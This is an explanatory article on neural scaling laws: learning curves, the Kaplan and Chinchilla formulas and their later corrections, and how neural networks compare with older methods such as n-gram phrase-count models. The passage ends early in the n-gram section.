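# Scaling laws, and whether more data makes neural models beat other methods

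## The claim, and how learning from more data is measured

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters, step by step until the predictions fit a set of examples. In many fields, the error falls with more data along a curve regular enough to extrapolate.

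Many people have concluded from that regularity that a neural network beats any alternative once the dataset is large enough. This conclusion needs separate evidence, because a network's error can fall with every doubling of the data and still stay above the error of an older method, which also learns from the data. Testing it requires measuring how each method's error changes as the data grows, but research on scaling laws mostly measures this only for neural networks.

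### Where the claim comes from

*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) made an early and much-cited case for more data. It came from work on a grammar checker at Microsoft Research and studied the choice between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Researchers at the time usually compared methods on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill collected a billion words and trained four methods on growing portions of them. The methods were winnow and the perceptron, which adjust weights on clues from the surrounding text; naive Bayes, which combines counts of such clues; and a very simple memory-based method, which used only the word before and the word after. Accuracy on a million words of newspaper text not used in training was still rising when the training text reached a billion words. Banko and Brill suggested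 that the field spend more effort on enlarging its collections of text and less on comparing algorithms on small ones.

Banko and Brill did not single out the perceptron, which is a one-layer neural network. One of their side results is evidence against a single winning method. The share of one method's errors that another got right fell from 26% at a million words to 16% at a billion, so their errors overlapped more with more data. Their result also depended on correct labels, which needed no manual work because well-edited text already contains the right word. When they used the methods to label extra text, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% at 100 million words, then dropped to 95.9% at 500 million, compared with 98.8% for a billion correctly labelled words.

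Eight years later, three researchers at Google, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, gave this view its slogan. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Pereira (2009) summed up their article as saying that researchers should stop acting as if their goal were extremely elegant theories, and should accept complexity and rely on data. This summary contrasts data with theory and doesn't mention neural networks. Google Research's *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* later applied the slogan to neural networks, examining whether deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, would keep improving on images as the training set grew.

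Most people have in mind a sketch by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses. In *Why is deep learning taking off* (2017), Ng draws performance against the amount of labelled data. The curve for an older algorithm, such as logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, turned into a probability), rises and then flattens. A small network ends somewhat higher, a medium one higher still, and a very large one keeps improving. Ng adds two qualifications that are often left out when the sketch is repeated. With little data, the ranking of the methods is not well defined and depends largely on how skilfully someone designs the inputs by hand. High performance also requires both a very large training set and a network large enough to use it. The sketch is a teaching aid and is not based on measurements.

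People often cite Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) alongside these claims, but it is about computation rather than data or neural networks. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward for good outcomes), argues that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation eventually beat methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge. He mentions data only in passing, as the "huge training sets" of speech recognition. One of his main examples is the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, which won by massive search with little learning. Another is speech recognition, where hidden Markov models, which are statistical methods but not neural networks, beat hand-written knowledge from the 1970s on. Sutton's more recent work fits this reading. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has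 co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

This makes it plausible that neural networks beat other methods wherever data is plentiful, but doesn't establish it. The claim is worth testing, and to test it we need to state it more precisely.

### Three claims in one

The statement that neural networks dominate given enough data can mean at least three things:

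- (a) In a given field, there is a dataset size above which the neural model wins.
- (b) Its lead then keeps growing as the data grows.
- (c) This happens in most fields.

For a network to dominate in the sense of (a), its error has to fall below that of the best available rival and stay below it at every larger dataset size. No experiment can refute the claim that a network will do this with "enough" data, because if it loses at a million examples, a defender can always answer that it would win at a billion. The claim is testable only if it limits the amount of data, and the natural limit is what the field has or could realistically collect.

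A growing lead is a stronger requirement, and whether a lead grows depends on how it is measured. Suppose one method's error falls from 10% to 2% while another's falls from 20% to 6%. The difference shrinks from ten percentage points to four, but the ratio of the second error to the first rises from two to three. Anyone who asserts (b) therefore has to say whether they mean the difference or the ratio. If both methods approach the same lowest possible error, the difference must eventually shrink, even if it grows at first.

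Claim (c) is about a count, so the result depends on which fields and which wins are counted. Networks are famous for winning in language, speech and images, so a list that starts from famous results will favour networks. A fair test has to include fields chosen without regard to whether networks succeed in them. It also has to treat a lead that appears only on the largest existing dataset differently from one that appears with less data, since a method that needs that much data to win does not dominate the field in practice.

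### Loss and the learning curve

In every such comparison, a method learns from training data, and researchers test it on separate, held-out data. If they tested it on the training data, a program that had only memorised its examples would get a perfect score. The score on the held-out data is the loss, an average of how wrong the predictions are. For a method that sorts images into classes, the loss can be the share of wrong answers.

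A language model predicts text one word or piece of a word at a time, assigning a probability to every possible continuation. Its usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual word, averaged over the text. For example, if the held-out text is "The dog barked loudly" and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.10, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.05, the negative logarithms are 2.30, 3.91, 1.61 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, about 2.7. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so cross-entropy is also called log-perplexity. Here the perplexity is about 15, which means that the predictions were on average as good as giving 15 words equal probability. Doubling all four probabilities would lower the loss by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

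A learning curve plots held-out loss against the amount of training data. To measure one, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, shuffled a dataset, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, and scored the resulting models on a single held-out set that overlapped with none of the portions. At each size they searched again for the best network size and training settings. This matters for any comparison because, as Viering and Loog (2021) point out in their review *The Shape of Learning Curves*, the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so a method tuned only once shows a worse curve than it could achieve.

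The formula that researchers most often fit to such curves, which Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, gives in this notation, is

L(D) = E + B × D^(−b)

Here L is the loss and D is the amount of data, in examples or, for text, in tokens (words or pieces of words). E is a floor, the loss that remains however large D becomes. The rest of the loss, the reducible part, follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to D raised to a fixed negative power. Plotting L − E against D on logarithmic axes therefore gives a straight line. B sets the line's height, and the exponent b sets its steepness.

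Small differences in the exponent b greatly change how much data is needed. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is four times as much when b = 0.5, about seven times when b = 0.35, and about 20,000 times when b = 0.07. Theory had often predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues mostly measured values between 0.07 and 0.35 for neural networks.

The floor can have two sources. One is the problem itself, since some outcomes can't be predicted from the inputs and some labels are wrong. This part is the irreducible loss, which neither more data nor a larger model removes. The other is the method, which can raise the floor if it is too rigid to represent the pattern. Logistic regression on raw inputs, for example, cannot express a rule in which two inputs matter only in combination, however many examples it is trained on. The flat line in Ng's sketch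 is a floor of this second kind, and a network that is too small for its data levels off for the same reason.

### Three regions, and why the middle is a power law

On real problems the formula describes only part of the curve, which Hestness and colleagues divide into three regions. In the first, the network has too little data to do better than guessing. For a task with 1,000 equally common classes, guessing gives a cross-entropy of about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), and their image networks stayed near that level until they had roughly 25 images per class. The second is the power-law region, where each new example reduces the loss by a predictable, shrinking amount. The third is a plateau at the irreducible loss. Hestness and colleagues reached the plateau only on toy problems, so they did not know where it was for their real tasks.

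An older method with a lot of built-in structure, meaning assumptions about the problem that its designers supplied so it doesn't have to learn them, can make useful predictions from a few dozen examples. A neural network with less built-in structure may still be in the guessing region at that point, performing near chance. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore show the network far behind without showing how either method's performance would change with more data.

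One explanation for the power law in the middle of the learning curve is that data contains a long tail of rare situations. Suppose the i-th most common situation occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+β), and a learner handles a situation correctly once it has seen it. After D examples, it has typically seen about the D^(1/(1+β)) most common situations. The situations it hasn't seen make up a share of roughly D^(−β/(1+β)), which is a power law with exponent β/(1+β). *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives this formula and traces it both to research on deep learning and to older studies of people doing assembly and repair work. With β = 1, the exponent is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a much heavier tail, it is 0.09, which is in the range of the measured values. But the paper also shows that a mixture of many exponential curves with different rates produces a power law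 that looks the same, so a straight line on logarithmic axes isn't enough to identify the cause.

The straight line is not guaranteed either. Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate, because the best-known studies of deep networks did not test it against other formulas. They review one study of decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions about their inputs. Across 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. An extrapolation far beyond the measured data therefore depends on the formula as well as on the method.

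### How curves cross

The crossing point is the dataset size at which a neural model's learning curve drops below its rival's. Crossings are common with other methods too. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of decision trees with logistic regression in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the more flexible trees ahead on the larger samples. In another comparison, of naive Bayes with logistic regression, the curves crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. Some of the remaining pairs might have crossed with more data. Part of the advantage people credit to neural networks may therefore be a general advantage of flexible methods over rigid ones.

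An invented example shows what a crossing depends on. A simple method has error 0.20 + D^(−0.5) and a network has error 0.05 + 3 × D^(−0.35), where D is the number of training examples. The simple method learns faster because its exponent is larger in magnitude, but its floor is four times as high. The last column of the table shows the same network after better training has reduced its multiplier from 3 to 1.5.

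| Training examples | Simple method | Network | Network, better trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.649 | 0.349 |
| 1,000 | 0.232 | 0.317 | 0.184 |
| 10,000 | 0.210 | 0.169 | 0.110 |
| 100,000 | 0.203 | 0.103 | 0.077 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

On the same task and data, the original network passes the simple method near 3,900 examples and the better-trained one passes it near 270. Halving one number has moved the crossing about fourteenfold. If the simple method did equally well at every data size, the shift would have been about sevenfold (2^(1/0.35)). It is larger because the simple method does worse with less data. Two teams with 1,000 examples each could therefore correctly report opposite winners if one used the original network and the other used the better-trained one.

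Improving the simple method also moves the crossing point. If better inputs lower its floor from 0.20 to 0.10, the original network needs about 100,000 examples to catch up. If they lower it to 0.05, the same as the network's, the curves never cross, because the simple method has both the smaller multiplier and the larger exponent. The network eventually overtakes the original simple method in this example only because its floor is lower. Its lead is 0.04 at 10,000 examples and 0.10 at 100,000, and it can never exceed 0.15, the difference between the two floors.

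A crossing point therefore applies to the two specific methods compared, with their inputs, settings and training procedures, not to neural networks and older methods in general. Measurements on real data also show how much these choices matter. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) compiled learning curves for 28 methods on hundreds of tables of data and examined 24 of the methods for irregularities. In about 14% of the curves, performance got significantly worse with more data at some point or failed to show steadily diminishing returns. The share was 28% for a basic neural network and 2% for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Yet most of the network's irregularities disappeared when the researchers rescaled each input column to a common mean and spread, a routine step. They used default settings throughout, so tuning might change the results again.

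### Four questions for every field

A report that a neural network has beaten an older method, or failed to, is hard to interpret without knowing what was compared. The same four questions clarify this in every field, from language to genetics.

1. Who was the rival? A network that beats a neglected baseline has shown less than one that beats a method which specialists have refined for decades.
2. Did the rival have the same data? Many networks first go through pretraining, a broad stage of learning on a large general dataset, before they see the task at hand. A comparison that counts only the examples for the task leaves that stage out. The rival may have had no means of using the extra data, but then the network's advantage lies in its access to more data, and the curves do not show which method learns better from the same amount.
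3. At what data size did the neural model pass it? The best answer comes from two learning curves over a range of sizes. A contest at a single size gives only a bound, since a win at a million examples is compatible with a crossing at a thousand or at 900,000.
4. What later moved that point? Better training settings, a larger network or pretraining can bring it down, sometimes by more than any new data would have done. Better inputs or more computation for the rival can push it up again.

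## How error falls with model size and data

Since 2017, several large studies have measured how neural networks' error falls as the networks and their training data grow. Developers use the resulting formulas to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

### Different slopes for different tasks

Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, ran the first broad set of these measurements, using about 50 years of processor time. The table gives the exponents they found for four kinds of task. The last column shows how much more data is needed to halve the error at each exponent, as long as the power law holds.

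| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word (cross-entropy) | 0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character (cross-entropy) | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translation (share of wrong tokens) | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Speech recognition (share of wrong characters) | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Images (first guess wrong) | 0.309 | about 9 times |
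| Images (first five guesses all wrong) | 0.488 | about 4 times |

The exponent depends on the measure as well as the task, as the two rows for images show. It also depends on whether network size stays fixed as the data grows. For translation, the error of two fixed-size networks fell with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, then levelled off. When the researchers chose the best network size for each amount of data, the error kept falling for longer but less steeply, and they projected an exponent of 0.128.

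Changing a network's design moved these curves up or down but barely changed their slope. For word prediction, Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs, which read text in order and carry a memory of it forward, with recurrent highway networks, which update their memory differently. Their exponents agreed to within about 1%. Deepening the LSTM from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse, but extra data helped it just as much. Two quite different speech recognisers shared an exponent of 0.299. For character prediction, a different training algorithm lowered the loss by about 5% and barely changed the exponent.

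In the formula L(D) = E + B × D^(−b), such improvements reduce B but don't change b. They can still save a lot of data, because the curves are so shallow. At an exponent of 0.094, lowering the loss by 5% would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data.

If the error curves of two networks have the same exponent and no floor, they never cross, so the network that is better on a small dataset stays better on a large one, by a constant ratio. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended testing new designs on small datasets, provided they are large enough for the power law to have begun. But they compared only neural networks, and only a few designs per task, so the advice does not apply to comparisons with an older method, whose curve may cross the network's.

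### Adding the size of the model

A network of fixed size eventually stops benefiting from more data. In the Baidu speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) gives a single formula that describes this levelling off.

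They started from two observations. If the dataset is fixed, enlarging the network lowers the error along a power law, down to a level that depends on the amount of data. If the network is fixed, adding data lowers the error along a power law, down to a level that depends on the network's size. The sum of two power laws and a constant satisfies both:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited network, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having limited data. Each of these terms can be reduced only by increasing its own variable. Rosenfeld and colleagues put the sum of E and these two terms inside another function that raises the error to the level of guessing when the network or the dataset is tiny.

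They tested the formula on six collections of images and three of text, varying the networks' size by a factor of up to about 4,000 in most cases. In one test they fitted it to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data. Its predictions of the error for larger networks and datasets were off by less than 5% on average. They kept all other training settings fixed, so they didn't have to search for new ones at the large scale to make the prediction.

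### The case for larger models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this kind of measurement to the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier token in its input, whereas an LSTM relies on its memory. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, collected 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets from 22 million tokens up to the full collection. Their N excludes the embeddings, which are the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers.

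They found three power laws, each of which holds when nothing else limits the model:

- For model size, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%.
- For data, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095. Doubling the tokens lowers it by about 6%.
- For training compute, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 arithmetic operations) and the model has the best size for its budget. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3%.

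The network's shape had little effect: varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. The choice between a transformer and an LSTM mattered more. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later tokens, which have more preceding text to draw on. Design can therefore matter a great deal when it determines how much of the input a network can use.

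Training compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only about 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024), this result influenced the size of OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, and of several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

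Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. If the data grew as slowly as they recommended, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions met at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though this estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. They concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point.

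### The case for more data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different recommendation. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.50.
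- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Plotted against model size, the loss formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size. It grew as C^0.49.
- They fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to all the runs, which gave C^0.46. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The best split follows from the formula by a short argument. Enlarging the model by 1% reduces the size term by about α percent of its value, and adding 1% more data reduces the data term by about β percent of its value. Each step costs 1% more compute. At the optimum, neither step can be a better bargain than the other, so

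α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Combined with C = 6ND, this means the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow as the square root of compute, so the number of tokens per parameter stays constant. The first two methods give about 20 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested the recommendation against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. They trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and almost five times as many tokens. The table shows the formula's results for both models, using the published constants.

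| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The data term is nearly five times the size term for Gopher and about twice the size term for Chinchilla. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size added 0.031 to the loss, but its extra training text removed 0.088. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would still have a loss of 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's.

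Chinchilla also did better on tests. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. The two models also differed in their training algorithm and slightly in their mix of data, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no other runs of that size, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of how compute was split between model size and data. It is still strong evidence that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used.

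The exponents for model size, 0.076 in Kaplan and colleagues' law and 0.34 in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla formula, are closer than they look, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues subtracted a floor first. With unlimited data, the slope of the whole loss in the Chinchilla formula is about 0.08 at 300 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion. Exponents are therefore comparable only if both teams treated the floor in the same way.

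### Why the two recommendations differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the adjustments training makes to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models, so the shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down, and those runs' loss was higher than it could have been.

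Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' procedure on two datasets and found that the best model size grew as about C^0.85. That is close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.88 before they corrected it for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments). They then made four changes in turn:

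- They counted the computation in the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. The omission understated the cost of the largest models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%. Correcting it lowered the exponent to 0.70.
- They shortened the warmup, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long warmup for every model, and some small models should have finished training before it ended. This lowered the exponent to 0.60.
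- They matched the decline of the learning rate to the length of each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested. The exponent fell only to 0.57.
- They tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other setting for each model size. The exponent fell to 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other, even with a learning rate that did not decline.

A separate calculation also suggests that Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.73 because their models were small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the same range of sizes, left the embeddings out of the parameter count as they had, and got an exponent close to theirs. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters but a negligible share of a large one's, so leaving them out changes the fitted exponent.

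Most of these errors were large for small models and slight for large ones. Such errors change the slope of a fitted line, so its predictions get worse the further someone extrapolates it.

### A correction to the Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' third method disagreed with the other two. With Chinchilla's compute, the formula's constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, when the other methods gave about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

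L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The Chinchilla paper's original fit had two faults. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The narrow margins of error were a warning sign, because they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

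In the new fit, α and β are nearly equal, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays close to 20. The predicted losses hardly change, at 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, but the terms within them do. Gopher's size term is 0.050 and its data term is 0.132, while Chinchilla's are nearly balanced at 0.082 and 0.075. An infinitely large model trained on Gopher's data would now reach a predicted loss of 1.95, slightly better than Chinchilla's. The estimated floor rose by 0.13, more than twice the difference between the two models in either fit. Formulas can therefore predict similar losses for existing models but different gains from further scaling.

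The ratio of 20 has held up well to other checks of the same data. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio stayed near 20 with either set. When they deliberately multiplied every count by a constant, the ratio changed but still did not vary with the compute budget. When they added a constant to every count, the ratio drifted as compute grew, much as it does when the embeddings are left out.

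### Why developers train far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. That compute doesn't include running the model afterwards, which takes about 2 × N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, however long the model was trained. If many people will use a model, training a smaller one for longer can take less compute overall.

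By the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half as many as Chinchilla, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same loss, or roughly 100 per parameter. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each token it reads or writes in use would take half as much, so its total compute would fall below Chinchilla's after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. A model with 7 billion parameters could never reach Chinchilla's loss by this formula, however much text it trained on, because its size term alone is 0.18, more than Chinchilla's size and data terms together.

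*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) extended the formula to include these running costs and tested the result by training small models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models were still improving at that ratio. However, formulas fitted to ordinary runs overstated how much the extra data helped in these extreme runs, so a small model may save less than in the example above.

The case for small models is stronger when a model answers each question several times and the best answer is chosen. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that training far past the Chinchilla ratio makes the best use of compute when developers budget for training and repeated attempts together. Its examples of models trained far past that ratio include Google's Gemma-7B, with about 860 tokens per parameter. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the ratio of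 data to active parameters (those a model uses for each token) had grown 3.1-fold per year since 2022 in models whose parameters anyone can download. Recent ones had about 400 tokens per parameter, or about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### Where the exponents might come from

The best-known theory derives the exponent from the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways the inputs vary. A photograph is millions of numbers, but photographs of a single cup differ mainly in its position, its angle and the lighting. In 2020, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued that this dimension, d, determines how fast a network improves.

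If D examples are spread evenly over a space with d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples is proportional to D^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples. If a network fills in its predictions between the examples with straight lines, and the true pattern is smooth, the error in its predictions is proportional to the square of that distance. The loss grows as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the distance. It therefore falls with the number of examples as a power law with exponent 4/d.

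Sharma and Kaplan made this argument for the number of parameters, since a larger network can divide the space into smaller regions and fit each one separately. They found the predicted relation in artificial tasks whose dimension they controlled. Yasaman Bahri and colleagues extended the theory to data in 2021 and distinguished a second case, in which a model of fixed size has far more data than it needs. The gap between the model's loss and its limit then comes mostly from random variation between samples of data, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

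The theory fits the finding that the exponent depends more on the task than on the network's design, but it is harder to test on language. Hestness and colleagues' exponent of 0.066 for words would mean about 61 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.366 for data would mean 11, mostly because only one of the fits includes a floor. The long-tail explanation, in which more data exposes a model to rarer situations, also produces power laws and doesn't involve dimension. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear why language models follow a power law, partly because several explanations cover squared error and are hard to extend to cross-entropy.

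The argument about distances applies to any method that fills in predictions between nearby examples, not only to neural networks. Kaplan and colleagues pointed to power laws in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and suggested that these might have a related cause.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

The main objection to extrapolation is that the curves may bend. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their data. When they fitted the smallest, middle and largest runs separately, they got different recommendations, and the trend suggested that their estimate of the best model size might still be too high. In 2022, Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a "broken" scaling law, which joins several power laws with smooth transitions. Researchers still use it as a point of comparison. *RoboJEPA* (2026), for example, studies models of a robot's surroundings,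 fitting the law to those with up to 2 billion parameters and checking its forecasts on those with 4 and 8 billion.

A formula with extra segments can fit a bend that has already appeared, but data from before the bend is little help in predicting where it will occur. Some bends come from poor training. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to depart from the power law on larger datasets, increasing the batch size and learning rate closed much of the gap.

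The additive formula has a more specific weakness. It assumes that the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on two large sets of training runs and found that enlarging the model and the dataset together lowered the loss by more than the two separate gains added up to. They introduced one more constant, k:

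L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting k vary cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in most tests. For the largest runs, well outside the range used for fitting, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set of runs but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. The larger of these errors matter because the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only 1% to 3%.

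The best split of compute between model size and data is much less certain than the loss. When extrapolated to the budgets of the largest current models, the two formulas give optimal numbers of tokens per parameter that differ by a factor of 100. One reason is that, for a fixed compute budget, the loss changes little as model size moves away from the best size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. The best size is therefore hard to locate, but a moderate mistake wastes little compute.

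Extrapolation can work very well within a single, carefully controlled setting. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a formula to small models of particle-physics data and then trained five larger ones, using up to 113 times the compute of any run in the fit. All five losses were within 0.7% of the prediction. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that even language models with a few million parameters follow scaling laws if researchers tune them rigorously, but it advises caution in extrapolating from them. The evidence supports forecasts over a few powers of ten for the same kind of model and data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats a scaling law as a local description whose slope can differ from one range to another.

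### Lower loss and better results

The formulas describe only a model's loss, but people who use the model care whether it answers correctly. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a steady fall in loss would make models better at useful tasks, and warned that abilities could change suddenly even while loss fell smoothly.

Chinchilla and Gopher show how loosely loss is connected to performance on particular tasks. Their losses differ by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the fit. Chinchilla scored 10.7 percentage points higher on one reading test for secondary-school students, but the two models tied at 81.8% on a test of common sense about physical objects. Chinchilla has the lower loss, yet it did worse in four of the 57 subjects in MMLU, including college mathematics and formal logic. A forecast of the loss is therefore a poor guide to how much better a model will be at a particular task, though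 it gives a fair idea of whether the model will be better on average.

Measured loss also depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into tokens, so losses reported by different laboratories are not directly comparable. The constants E, A and B change with these choices too.

All of these studies compare neural networks only with other neural networks, so they don't show at what point neural networks overtake older methods. Older methods can improve just as regularly. Hestness and colleagues noted that the results of Banko and Brill, whose methods were mostly not neural, also appear to follow a power law.

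## Predicting the next word: phrase counts against neural networks

Language modelling allows an unusually clean comparison between neural networks and an older method, counting phrases, which used to be the standard way to predict the next word. Counting takes so little computation that researchers could apply it to as much text as anyone had collected. Both methods produce probabilities, so researchers can score them with the same measure, perplexity.

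### How an n-gram model works

An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it. Training consists of counting. The estimated probability of a word is

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

Suppose the whole training text is these four sentences:

- The cat sat on the mat.
- The cat sat on the sofa.
- The dog sat on the mat.
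- The dog slept on the rug.

To continue "sat on the", a 4-gram model uses the three places where that phrase occurs in the training text. "Mat" follows twice and "sofa" once, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. The phrase "lay on the" never occurs, so the model drops the first word and uses the counts for "on the", which give 1/2 for "mat" and 1/4 each for "sofa" and "rug". Researchers call this backing off, and the model repeats it until it reaches a phrase that the text contains.

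The phrase "sat on the rug" causes a different problem. The text contains "sat on the" but never follows it with "rug", so the model doesn't back off and gives "rug" a probability of zero. A single such word in the test text makes the perplexity infinite. A crude remedy, Stupid Backoff, takes the estimate from the shorter phrase and multiplies it by a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 0.4, "rug" scores 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1. The three scores then add up to 1.1, so they are no longer probabilities.

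Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method, subtracts a fixed amount from each count, then shares out the freed probability according to how many different words have come before each shorter phrase. Subtracting 0.5 from the counts for "mat" and "sofa" frees a third of the probability. Only one word has come before each of "on the mat", "on the sofa" and "on the rug", so each last word gets an equal share, 0.11.

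| Word after "sat on the" | Plain counts | Stupid Backoff | Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| sofa | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| rug | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

### Trillions of words

Google took this method furthest. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues introduced Stupid Backoff and trained n-gram models on up to two trillion tokens, storing as many as 300 billion n-grams. The models helped a translation system choose the most natural wording.

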